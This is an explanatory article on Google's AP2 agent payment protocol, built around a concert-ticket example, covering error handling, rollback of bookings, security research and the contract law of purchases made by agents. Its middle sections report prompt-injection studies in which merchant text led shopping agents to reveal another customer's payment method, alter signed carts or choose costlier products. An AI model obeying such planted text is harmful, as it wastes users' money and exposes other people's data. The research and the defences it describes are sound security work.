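The outcome is different if the seller adds the $40 fee after it has signed a cart for $980 and the wallet has released a token for that amount. The *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which sets out how to use AP2 within Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), requires the seller to confirm that the items and totals in the mandate match the current checkout. The totals no longer match, so the seller has to reject the order. Google's error codes for merchants include a message for a changed total, but it is a warning rather than an error. An agent that reacts only to errors would not detect the fee until the order failed.

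### AP2's four error codes

When a verifier rejects a mandate, its receipt contains an error code. AP2 defines four:

| Code | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid_credential` | The mandate fails verification, for example because a signature is wrong | Nothing, the error is final |
| `invalid_mandate` | The mandate doesn't approve the requested action | Nothing, the error is final |
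| `unresolved_constraint` | The verifier doesn't recognize a constraint, or can't confirm that the purchase satisfies it | The user can approve the exact cart or use an ordinary checkout |
| `mandates_not_supported` | The verifier doesn't accept mandates for this action | The user can use an ordinary checkout |

AP2 doesn't specify which code applies to a total that is over the limit. The natural choice is `invalid_mandate`, because the wallet can evaluate the limit, and $1,020 exceeds it. But the definition of `unresolved_constraint` covers any case in which the verifier is "unable to verify" that a purchase conforms, and some developers might read that as including a purchase that plainly doesn't. Two wallets might then handle the same $20 excess differently, one ending the attempt and the other prompting the user to return. UCP's own list has seven codes for problems with mandates, such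 as an expired mandate, but none for an exceeded amount.

A receipt can also include a readable explanation, such as "$20 over the limit", but AP2 makes this optional. Without an explanation, the agent has to work out whether the price, the card or the payee caused the rejection.

A "final" error presumably means only that the closed mandate can't be used again. AP2 doesn't forbid the user from approving the same seats directly. The rejection also lets the agent try another purchase under the open mandate.

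### Bringing the user back

If the wallet or the seller returns `unresolved_constraint`, the purchase can switch to human present. The trusted surface shows the user the two seats in row 6 and the total of $1,020. If the user approves, the resulting closed mandates cover only that cart. The verifiers then have no open mandate to test, so the $1,000 limit no longer matters.

Monday's open mandates are still valid. Under AP2, the agent is supposed to narrow an open mandate after using it successfully, but it didn't use one for this purchase. Unless its software discards the open mandates, the agent could buy two more tickets for up to $1,000 before midnight.

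A seller can also require confirmation even when the purchase satisfies every constraint. UCP's *Checkout Capability* lets a seller require the user's review for reasons such as a first purchase or a large order, and gives orders over $500 as an example. The seller must then provide a link where the user can finish the purchase. With a $500 threshold, even two seats for $940 would have to wait for the user. A UCP checkout stays open for six hours unless the seller sets a different time, but this doesn't necessarily reserve the items, and "out of stock" is one of the protocol's standard errors.

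### Six possible responses

The system can respond to the extra $20 in several ways, and each gives the decision to someone different:

| Response | Who decides | Cost | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The wallet or another verifier | The user may miss tickets they wanted | An attacker who can inflate the total can block the purchase |
| Look for another offer | The agent, within the mandate | Time, and perhaps worse seats | An agent that earns commission can favour a partner |
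| Ask for a one-time exception | The user | An interruption, and perhaps the seats | Sellers can add fees late and rely on users to accept them |
| Widen the mandate | The user | A new signature and more money at risk | An agent can push the limit up in small steps |
| Hold the seats | The seller | Lost sales for the seller, or a fee for the user | Agents can hold seats that nobody intends to buy |
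| Buy and allow reversal | The user in advance, and the seller through its refund terms | Refund fees and money tied up | Buyers can reserve tickets for free and return them |

Asking is usually better than simply refusing, because the only alternative to a question is to give up these seats. Let *p* be the probability that the user agrees, *d* the probability that the seats sell out during the wait, *B* the benefit of the purchase to a user who wants it, and *c* the cost of the question. The agent should ask when

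*p*(1 − *d*)*B* > *c*

If the tickets are worth $1,100 to the user, *B* is $80. If asking costs $1 and there is a 50% chance that the seats sell out, the agent should ask whenever the chance that the user will agree is above 2.5%.

The choice is harder when the mandate permits an alternative, such as row 22 seats for $900, because those seats could also sell out while the agent waits for an answer about row 6. Buying them as a backup would leave the user with four tickets if they then accepted row 6, unless the row 22 tickets were refundable. Frequent requests for small exceptions could also lead users to approve them without reading them.

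An exception covers one cart, whereas a wider mandate applies to every offer until it expires. Widening the mandate makes sense if all three sellers charge similar fees, because with exceptions the user would have to answer a new question each time a pair of seats sold out. But the old mandates would still be valid, so the agent could buy twice.

The seller could solve the timing problem by holding row 6 for ten minutes while the user decides, but it has little reason to do this when other buyers are waiting. A deposit would discourage agents from holding seats needlessly, but it would also charge users who say no.

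Buying first and reversing later has to be set up in advance, because AP2 doesn't let the wallet approve a payment that breaks the limit. The user could sign a $1,050 limit on Monday and tell the agent to go above $1,000 only for refundable tickets. AP2 has no constraint that requires a right to a refund, so the agent's own software would have to follow that instruction. The seller's signed cart can at least record the refund terms, as in AP2's sneaker example, where the cart lists "30-day returns".

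### When one step succeeds and the next fails

If the wallet refuses the $1,020 purchase, the user has no tickets but hasn't lost any money. Recovery is harder when the agent has already paid for part of a larger task. Suppose the user also wanted a train and a hotel, and the agent booked both on Thursday but can't get tickets on Friday.

A common way to handle this is the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 for long-running database operations. Each step has a compensating step that makes up for its effects. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything it has completed, in reverse order:

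| Step | Result | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the train | Succeeds | Return the train tickets, less a $10 fee |
| 2. Book the hotel | Succeeds | Cancel the room for free |
| 3. Buy the concert tickets | Fails | None needed |

Here the system cancels the hotel and then returns the train tickets. The user still loses $10, because compensation doesn't always restore the original situation.

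In another method, two-phase commit, every company first promises that it can complete its part, and then they all confirm together. This avoids a half-booked trip, but each company has to hold its seat or room while it waits for the others. A simpler precaution is to buy the scarce tickets first and then book the hotel, which is easy to cancel.

Compensating steps can fail too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that each one is a separate operation that needs its own permission. AP2's two kinds of mandate authorize purchases but don't state whether the agent may cancel them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that current production systems are further from supporting rollback than any other part of its design.

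### How well do agents recover?

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to teams of language-model agents. The system records what each agent did, how to reverse it, and how the steps depend on one another. If a flight booking fails, the system can cancel the hotel and train booked for the same trip. Separate agents with narrow tasks check the plan, because Chang and Geng consider models unreliable at finding their own mistakes.

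They tested the system on planning problems such as organizing a Thanksgiving dinner and getting people to a wedding. They report that it kept to constraints and adapted to disruptions significantly better than standalone models. These tests are stronger evidence that a system can keep track of a changing plan than that it can get a refund from a hotel.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on prompts to a language model for some operations, so a model's mistake can spoil the recovery. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), RAC instead uses a log of completed actions to trigger the compensating steps.

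An agent might also retry a failed step, but the seller may have charged the card before the error appeared. *Agent libOS* therefore blocks automatic retries after an unknown outcome until there is enough evidence of what happened. Similarly, under UCP, shopping platforms should check the status of an order in progress and not treat a checkout as cancelled until the seller confirms the cancellation.

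A service can detect duplicate requests if every attempt carries the same identifier, but *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a language model can generate a new one when it retries. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints and return the agent to one after a crash. In the paper's example, an agent sends $500 to Bob with a new reference number, then crashes because of a faulty reply from a service that Bob controls. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent pays again but generates a different reference number, so the bank accepts the transfer as new and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

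The researchers tested this with Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank:

| Condition | Runs with a duplicate payment |
|---|---|
| Agent restored from a checkpoint | 10 of 10 |
| No restore | 0 of 10 |

Another test covered single-use approvals. After a restore, an agent could reuse an approval on a different target if the server checked only the approval's signature, and both attempts succeeded. When the server kept its own record of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

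This was a small test with one model. But Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including repeated charges and emails sent twice. They propose a system that logs irreversible actions. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the logged one. If the two mean the same thing, the system returns the earlier result instead of acting again. If they differ, it blocks the new request until someone explicitly starts a separate branch of the task. The researchers haven't built or tested this system, and the second model could also make mistakes.

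A wallet that keeps its own record of used mandates would be a more dependable defence for AP2, because restoring the agent doesn't erase that record. AP2 requires the agent's receipts to be protected from its language model, but a framework that rewinds all the agent's data could still delete the receipt for the first purchase.

### A correct halt that costs the user money

Retries and compensating steps cannot recover every loss. Bhatia and Neuman describe a user who asks an agent to secure a rental apartment. The agent may pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and send only the documents the application requires. The user forfeits the deposit if the application isn't completed.

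The user's agent pays the deposit and sends the paperwork to the letting agency's agent. Because of an outdated permission or a malicious prompt, the agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the excessive request and stops the process. The user's data is safe, but the deposit is gone, the application is incomplete, and the user receives only an error message.

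Changing the order of the steps wouldn't help, because the deposit holds the apartment while the agency checks the applicant. A person who refused to hand over the documents might lose the deposit too. But Bhatia and Neuman argue that a person could negotiate, complain to someone more senior, or decide that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy, whereas the monitor made that choice for the user.

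They want the system to show the user a short summary before it abandons a task with an irreversible loss at stake. The summary would list what the agents have completed, what they have undone, what is still pending, and what nobody can reverse. Meanwhile, the monitor could block the documents without ending the application.

This seems right when the user can reply in time, but Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that the user may be asleep or offline. A dishonest agency could also take the deposit first and then demand private data, knowing that the user will think they must give up either the money or the data. The summary should therefore state that the request goes beyond what the user agreed to, and include an option to challenge it.

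### Should the permission include the remedy?

SagaLLM keeps its compensating steps in the plan for the whole task. Bhatia and Neuman argue that this fails when the task passes to another company, whose agent has never seen the plan. That agent receives only a capability token, a signed permission that plays much the same role as a mandate. They want the token's issuer to include the compensating action in it. A permission to book a hotel, for example, could also contain an instruction to cancel the room if the concert ticket purchase fails.

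Bhatia and Neuman argue that if a token gives an agent the authority to incur a cost, it should also give the agent the authority and instructions to remedy it. This is their answer to the objection that compensation belongs to the workflow, the plan that coordinates the steps, and not to authorization.

Their answer is convincing about authority but less so about instructions. The hotel needs to know that the agent may cancel, and a signed permission is a good way to prove it. But the best remedy depends on what happens after the user signs. If the concert tickets sell out on Friday, the user might still want to visit the city, and an automatic cancellation would lose them the room. It would be sensible to specify in the token who may cancel and that refunds go back to the original card, but leave the decision about whether to cancel to the workflow.

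A token also can't create a right to a refund. A cancellation instruction signed by the user doesn't change the hotel's terms if they are non-refundable. The remedy is reliable only if the hotel has agreed to it too, for instance by signing a booking that includes the cancellation terms. Even then, Bhatia and Neuman accept that no token could have recovered the rental deposit.

### Should each reversal count against the agent?

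Easy reversal might also make agents more careless. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that if mistakes are easy to undo, developers may let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants so that the agents ask fewer questions. Economists call this moral hazard, because the developer gets a smoother product while others pay for the repeated bookings and cancellations.

Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in agents. The similar claim that drivers take more risks when they wear seatbelts is still disputed. As a remedy, Bhatia and Neuman propose permanently recording each reversal, much as airlines record near misses even when nobody is hurt, and lowering the reputation score of the agent that caused it.

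A record of reversals is useful, but automatically penalising them could discourage good behaviour. An agent that books a refundable room and cancels it when a friend drops out has served the user well. If every cancellation lowered its score, it would have a reason to leave unwanted bookings in place. A seller could also cancel orders to damage the score of an agent it disliked. A fairer score would account for who caused each reversal, the agent's errors relative to its total purchases, and the mistakes it failed to reverse.

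The agent must also be unable to remove the evidence. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking and repairing AI-written workflows, puts every repair through the same checks as any other action and adds it to the history. A repair can't delete the evidence that triggered it, so repeated failures stay visible even after the system has corrected them.

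## How can a valid mandate still lead to the wrong purchase?

Checks on a mandate can detect a price over the limit or a cart that changed after signing, but they can't detect a bad choice the agent made before the cart was signed. Suppose a ticket seller has floor seats in row 6 and row 22, both at $900 a pair, and wants to get rid of row 22. If false text on the seller's page leads the agent to pick row 22, the seller signs that cart, the agent signs the closed mandates, and the purchase has valid signatures and hashes and meets every limit.

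A signature protects a document only after someone signs it. Before then, the agent reads product descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents, much of it written by outsiders. AP2 leaves product catalogues to the surrounding commerce protocol, and its designers assume that nobody can reliably stop text from outsiders from misleading a language model.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found real websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

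### What manipulated text can achieve

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) ran a small first test of AP2's original version in January 2026. They built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it one task, finding basketball shoes, ten times under each condition. When the product text was manipulated, the agent ranked the attacker's shoes first in all ten trials. In a separate test where the user was the attacker, the agent exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 51%, so the study showed that these attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed.

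A larger study followed in September. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran Google's unmodified sample software for AP2 version 0.2. In their tests the user was honest and a merchant controlled the misleading text, which had three different effects:

| Effect of the manipulation | Model | Trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
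| The agent looked up another customer's payment method | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 78.6–95.7% |
| The signed cart did not match the listing | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42.3–68.8% |
| The agent chose a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63.4–81.4% |

AP2's sample agents use the small 2.5 model by default, and the 3.1 model is its successor. Attempts to manipulate the choice of product succeeded in only 23.3% of trials on the 2.5 model. The lookups exposed a label for the other customer's card, such as "Mastercard ending in 4242".

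The intervals account only for chance. The researchers reworded the attacks between rounds, which raised the success rate from 32% to 60% and then 90% for lookups, and from 14% to 34% and then 56% for carts. So the final rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve against this software, not how often an agent would go wrong on an ordinary shop's pages. For product choice, the researchers scored the agent's recommendation, which a user who was present could still have refused.

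The lookup and cart attacks contained instructions, and developers can train a model to ignore instructions in a product description. The choice attack contained only false statements of fact, which are harder to resist because an agent has to rely on the seller for some facts when it shops.

The weakness also appears outside AP2. In tests of two unrelated agent systems, manipulated text led agents to choose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on one system and 29 of 30 on the other. The agents never chose that product without the manipulated text.

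### Does a better model solve the problem?

Louck and colleagues tested the choice attack on 17 Google models, and it succeeded at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. It succeeded in 41.1% of trials against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but in only 1.2% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (interval 0.2% to 6.5%). Claude Opus 5 checked availability with the merchant, suggested another option or declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand. Models can therefore resist this kind of manipulation, but paying for a more capable model doesn't guarantee resistance. The attack succeeded in 67.1% of trials against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model than those in AP2's samples.

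Whether an agent resists misleading text can also depend on how the text reaches it. Google's consumer assistant rejected a misleading statement in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same statement on a web page, which is how merchants' text normally arrives, it followed the statement in all 12 trials.

In November 2026, Slobodan Manic of the publication No Hacks tested a simpler deception on nine newer models by sending them to buy Christmas presents within a budget (Search Engine Journal, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*). Each present had ten listings, one of which was an obvious fake, such as a $6 candle with a perfect rating from 39,000 reviews beside real candles at $24 to $40.

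Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company, bought it in 60%. The top models from Google and OpenAI bought it in 16% and 22%. An ordinary request for the best value made the agents easier to fool. Across all nine models, it raised the rate of buying the fake from 19%, when the user stated no preference, to 53%.

In a test with fictional shops, AI models described a deal as suspicious 315 times and bought the fake in 137 of those cases. They could have asked the user, but never did. *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), a Russian report on the test, notes that consumer apps may add checks that the bare models lacked.

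### Checking the lookup and the cart

A payment protocol can't control which model each company uses, so Louck and colleagues propose A-VIP, a defence that checks the agent's actions and works differently at each stage of the purchase.

In AP2's sample software, the agent gives the wallet a customer's email address and receives that customer's payment methods, so misleading text could make the agent ask for somebody else's account. A-VIP prevents this by not letting the agent name a customer. The wallet instead identifies the customer from the login session and returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant.

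Software records each product, price and currency when the agent sees the listing. It later checks that every line in the signed cart matches that record, that the quantity is within the user's request, and that the total adds up. The payment must also go to the merchant that listed the product.

If the listing offered two tickets at $450 each, for example, a cart that charged $480 each would fail. Checking only the user's $1,000 limit would not have caught the increase, because the total is $960. Legitimate fees can pass if the seller displayed them or the user's request allows for them.

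The cart checks rejected all seven types of altered cart in the researchers' tests. For lookups, the researchers used a program to check every possible state of a simplified model and found no way to reach another customer's account. Neither defence raised false alarms in the evaluation, because both compare identities and numbers instead of judging whether text looks malicious. A-VIP's text scanner, which plays only a secondary role, wrongly blocked 12% of harmless samples in a stress test.

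The cart checks depend on an accurate record of the listing. Louck and colleagues assume that the shopping agent keeps this record honestly, whereas AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. A real system should therefore use separate code to keep the record, so that the language model cannot alter it.

### Why the choice is harder to check

When misleading text changes only which product the agent chooses, the cart still contains a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP's cart checks accepted all 68 manipulated carts of this kind. Comparing the cart with the listing cannot detect the manipulation, because the two match.

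A-VIP instead asks the user to confirm the purchase when the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests where a more expensive product was right and the user had set no budget, but none of the eight where the user had set a budget.

Louck and colleagues seem too optimistic when they say that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing protection. Under their rule, a stated budget counts as approval to spend up to that amount, so it would also remove the question when manipulation led to the purchase. The concert-goer, who set a limit of $1,000, would get no warning about a manipulated choice at $900.

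Even without a budget, the rule wouldn't flag row 22 if row 6 cost the same. The $6 candle would pass because it is the cheapest option, and a tighter limit can't catch a fake that is priced too low.

### When the mandate itself is wrong

Manipulation can also change the limits before the user signs them. Aviv and colleagues cover this in their August 2026 analysis of AP2 version 0.2. They list 48 threats and consider five architectures, from one agent on each side to a marketplace with many sellers, because the way a company connects its agents and tools affects what an attacker can reach. Eight threats were high-risk in at least one architecture.

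No complete public AP2 deployment was available, so the researchers built their own test system. They demonstrated all eight high-risk threats there, in five scenarios:

| What the attacker achieved | Proposed protection |
|---|---|
| The user wanted to spend at most $50 but signed a mandate for up to $80, payable to anyone | The approval screen shows the exact maximum and rejects one above the user's limit |
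| A merchant used wallet functions reserved for other parties | The wallet checks the caller's identity and role on every request |
| A merchant obtained a payment token for a rival's customer | The wallet separates each merchant's records |
| The agent used AP2's older version without anyone noticing | The agent refuses any version except the expected one |
| The wallet and payment processor skipped an extra identity check | They accept only signed risk information from an approved source |

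In the $50 scenario, the mandate's constraints work correctly but contain the wrong terms. An $80 charge passes because the user signed an $80 limit. The result resembles an honest translation error, except that a merchant caused it. The approval screen showed the higher limit but presented the difference as room for checkout costs, and the user accepted that explanation.

In the concert ticket example, ordinary code could prevent this particular change by comparing the limit in the draft with the $1,000 the user typed.

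The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they would be in real deployments. The risk scores need similar care. Each is the average of a conventional severity score and a score for how much AI-specific behaviour increases the risk, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations rather than known real-world exploits:

| Threat | Conventional severity | AI-specific score | Final score |
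|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what the agent reads before signing | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (high) |
| Reusing a valid mandate, with a single agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (medium) |

Reusing a mandate ranks lower even though its conventional severity is higher. The list of eight is therefore a guide to threats that are both serious and specific to AI, and a company shouldn't ignore a threat just because it isn't on the list. Eight outside experts who applied the same method gave the same risk level as the original assessment in 111 of 120 ratings. This suggests people can apply the method consistently, but it doesn't show that the scores predict losses.

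### Stopping someone from using a mandate again

In a replay attack, someone reuses a valid mandate or attaches it to another purchase. The hashes and keys in AP2 version 0.2 prevent a thief who copies the payment mandate for row 6 from using it to pay for a different order.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* proposed another defence for AP2's first version. The defence gives each mandate a random value that a verifier accepts only once. Louck and colleagues report that this adds about 3.8 milliseconds. The verifier has to store the values it has accepted, or it could accept the same mandate twice.

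These defences help only if the parties use them. In the scenario where the agent fell back to the older version of AP2, the purchase lost the replay protection added in version 0.2, yet later signature checks still passed. Replay defences can stop a seller from charging twice for row 22, but they don't stop the seller from misleading the agent into buying it in the first place.

### What does a $1,000 limit leave exposed?

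AP2 relies mainly on constraints to limit the damage from manipulation. According to its *Security and Privacy Considerations*, checking these constraints keeps the worst financial and logical effects "strictly bounded" even if the agent chooses badly.

There is good evidence for part of this claim. Louck and colleagues took manipulated purchases from 27 models and applied the two constraints that AP2's sample agent for absent users fills in. The list of allowed payees rejected all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A limit equal to the product's displayed price rejected all 534 carts with an inflated price, but it accepted all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item because the total hadn't changed. AP2's line-item constraint wasn't part of this test, but it should reject an extra item listed on a separate line.

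A limit that leaves room for normal price changes also leaves room for a bad purchase. This table shows how much a mandate with a $1,000 maximum per payment could cost a misled user:

| What happens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Suitable tickets cost $940, but the agent pays $1,000 for equivalent ones | $60 |
| Suitable tickets cost $600, but the agent pays $1,000 for equivalent ones | $400 |
| The agent pays $1,000 for worthless tickets with no refund | $1,000 |
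| The agent does this three times under a reusable mandate with no total budget | $3,000 |

A mandate that permits *n* payments of up to *M* each exposes the user to a loss of up to *n* × *M*, unless a budget constraint sets a lower total. The concert-goer's single-purchase mandate should limit the loss to $1,000, provided the parties prevent duplicate orders.

The limit caps only one user's loss, but the same misleading page can reach many agents. If 1,000 users each had a $1,000 limit and the page led every agent to spend the full amount on worthless tickets, they would lose $1 million in total. A seller could also make a large profit from small overcharges that few people notice.

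The constraints also don't cover every harm. The sample agent looks up payment methods before a cart exists, so no mandate can prevent it from exposing another customer's details at that stage. "Strictly bounded" fairly describes one user's spending when the constraints are complete and correct, but not everything an agent might do.

A short list of trusted sellers may protect the concert-goer more than a slightly lower price limit. An unknown scam shop can't collect even $50 if the mandate permits only three established sellers. But the list wouldn't protect the concert-goer from misleading text on those sellers' own pages.

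Constraints also can't prevent a wrong purchase if they are missing. AP2's sample agent for human-present purchases leaves them empty, so the software has nothing to test and finds no violation. The user is still supposed to approve the exact cart, but a user who sees row 22 for $900 may not know that row 6 was available at the same price. The trusted surface could help by showing a few alternatives that the agent rejected, provided the list doesn't come only from the seller who benefits.

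### Fixes since the studies

Louck and colleagues reported the account lookup problem to Google, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer. The fix depended on another unresolved issue, and the problem still occurred in the current sample software when the researchers wrote their September paper. Their separate reports of the attacks on the agent's choice were still under review.

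As of early December 2026, no public version of AP2 after 0.2 appears to have fixed these problems. Google is handing ownership of the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, so changes to the standard will probably go through FIDO's working groups. Companies using the sample software can restrict account lookups and fill in the constraints themselves without waiting for a new standard.

The framework American Express published in October and the one EMVCo is developing could help banks notice a charge that departs from the user's approved instructions, but not a manipulated choice that fits those instructions, such as row 22 for $900.

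## When does an agent's purchase bind the user, and which text counts?

If the agent's order for two non-refundable seats in row 22 formed a contract with the seller, the user generally has to pay for them, even if the user thinks they are too far from the stage. Courts in the United States, England and Singapore mostly decide such questions by what people expressed, because a seller can't know what a buyer privately wanted.

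The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judgment on automated trading, illustrates this with *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871. A racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer after the trainer's manager received a sample, then refused them because they were new and he had wanted old ones. The court held that a buyer's mistake about the quality of the goods doesn't undo the sale, even if the seller notices it and stays silent. The trainer could get out of the sale only if the farmer knew the trainer thought he was being promised old oats.

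A user who believes every floor seat is close to the stage is in much the same position as the trainer. The seller offered row 22, and the agent accepted it.

The signed mandate is strong evidence of what the user expressed, but it isn't the contract of sale. A court could also consider the cart, the chat, the approval screen and the seller's page.

### Authority without a legal agent

If a friend bought the tickets, a court would ask whether the friend had authority. Actual authority comes from the user's words or conduct towards the friend, and covers what the friend could reasonably believe the user wanted. Apparent authority comes from the user's words or conduct towards the seller. If the user introduces the friend as their buyer but privately sets a $1,000 limit, a $1,200 purchase may still bind the user, because the seller couldn't have known about the limit. The user can then claim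 against the friend.

Software can't be an agent in this legal sense, because it can't owe duties or pay compensation. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The company that runs a shopping agent could still be the user's legal agent.

Courts may still find apparent authority useful. AP2 normally hides the $1,000 limit from the seller, much as the user did with the friend. The wallet should refuse a $1,200 payment, but if it failed to check, the seller would have a reasonable argument for keeping the sale. The seller couldn't make that argument about the wrong night, because the checkout mandate it received names the Saturday show.

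### US rules on automated orders

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The user therefore can't escape a purchase merely because they were unaware of it when the agent made it.

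The act's official comments explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Its drafters had in mind software that follows preset instructions, such as a computer that reorders stock. They also foresaw that programs could learn and devise new instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

Section 10, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Effect of change or error*, gives people two ways to undo an order. The first applies if the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors, only one followed it, and the other would have caught the error by following it. The second applies if an individual makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's software and the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also promptly report the mistake, return the goods as instructed,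 and not have benefited from them.

| What went wrong | Effect under section 10 |
|---|---|
| The user types 12 instead of 2 into the seller's chatbot, which orders at once | The user can cancel if they meet the conditions |
| The same slip, but a confirmation screen showed 12 | The right to cancel doesn't apply |
| The order changes from 2 to 12 in transmission, and only the seller skips the agreed check | The user can cancel |
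| The user asks for 2, but their own agent orders 12 | The general law of mistake applies |

The last row matters most for shopping agents. Under the comments, the individual's right covers only human errors, so it doesn't apply when an agent misreads a correct request. It may not even apply when a user mistypes a request to their own agent, since that agent isn't the seller's software. An approval screen that displays the wrong number also weakens the user's position, because it gives them a chance to correct the error.

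### Purchases that nobody expected

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, is a template that countries can enact. Like the US act, it recognizes contracts that no person reviewed. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, softens this rule. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

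1. The party using the system couldn't reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

This is how the test might apply to the concert tickets:

| Purchase | Could the user have expected it? | Should the seller have known it was unexpected? | Can the seller rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 22, under a mandate for any floor seats | Yes | No | Yes |
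| 200 tickets, under a mandate for two | No | Yes, from the mandate | No |
| The wrong concert, ordered on the shop's ordinary pages | No | No | Yes |
| Row 22, after the seller planted false text for agents | Debatable | Yes | Perhaps not |

Under this test, a mandate can help the user by giving the seller notice that a purchase is outside its terms. It can also help the seller, because the user will find it harder to call a purchase within those terms unexpected.

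The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes model rules for "digital assistants" that make contracts for consumers. The institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, approved the rules in 2025, but they aren't legislation. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm purchases, object to them, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's action is attributed to the consumer if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

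At the institute's webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that this could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also questioned whether the rules treat assistants as tools, given the rules' similarities to agency law. Her second point seems right, because a limit on which actions bind the consumer works much like a limit on an agent's authority.

Businesses could settle the matter by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, a working draft that the institute hasn't approved, offer three definitions of an unexpected outcome:

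- an action outside the parameters or purposes in the contract
- an action that the parties couldn't reasonably have expected
- an action that departs from the parameters or objectives the user set in the system

Suppose a company's contract lets its agent buy any floor seats, but the company tells the agent to get close to the stage. If the agent buys floor seats in row 22, that outcome would be expected under the first definition but arguably unexpected under the third. A seller could therefore lose the sale under the third definition because of an instruction it never saw. One version of the draft reduces this uncertainty by keeping the company bound unless it objects promptly.

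Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to bring the UN model law into EU law or to use voluntary guidance and contract terms. A study to inform that decision was due in 2026.

### Whose knowledge counts? Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. That program had supplied most of the exchange's regular buy and sell orders, so few remained.

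The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might not be able to repay loans of ether, a cryptocurrency. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, offered by a trading company called B2C2. B2C2's program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The programs made 13 trades at roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth around 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

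Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake that invalidated the trades. No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge would determine whether B2C2 had known of any mistake. The majority looked to the programmer, because the programs were deterministic and could only do what people had programmed them to do. It considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

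The trial judge had found that the programmer chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, not to take advantage of anyone. The majority accepted this and held that the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. Their mistake was closer to the trainer's mistake about the oats. The trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

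Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 had recognized the problem as soon as it saw the trades and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the court could undo the trades without harming anyone who had relied on them.

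The two approaches could lead to different results for shoppers. Suppose an agent pays $94,000 for a pair of $940 tickets because of a mix-up between dollars and cents. Under the majority's approach, the seller might keep the money if its programmer had never considered such an error. Under Mance's, the user should recover it, because any honest seller would recognize the mistake. Mance's approach seems better suited to consumers, who rarely negotiate who bears the risk of a software fault, but the majority's gives businesses more certainty that a completed trade will stand.

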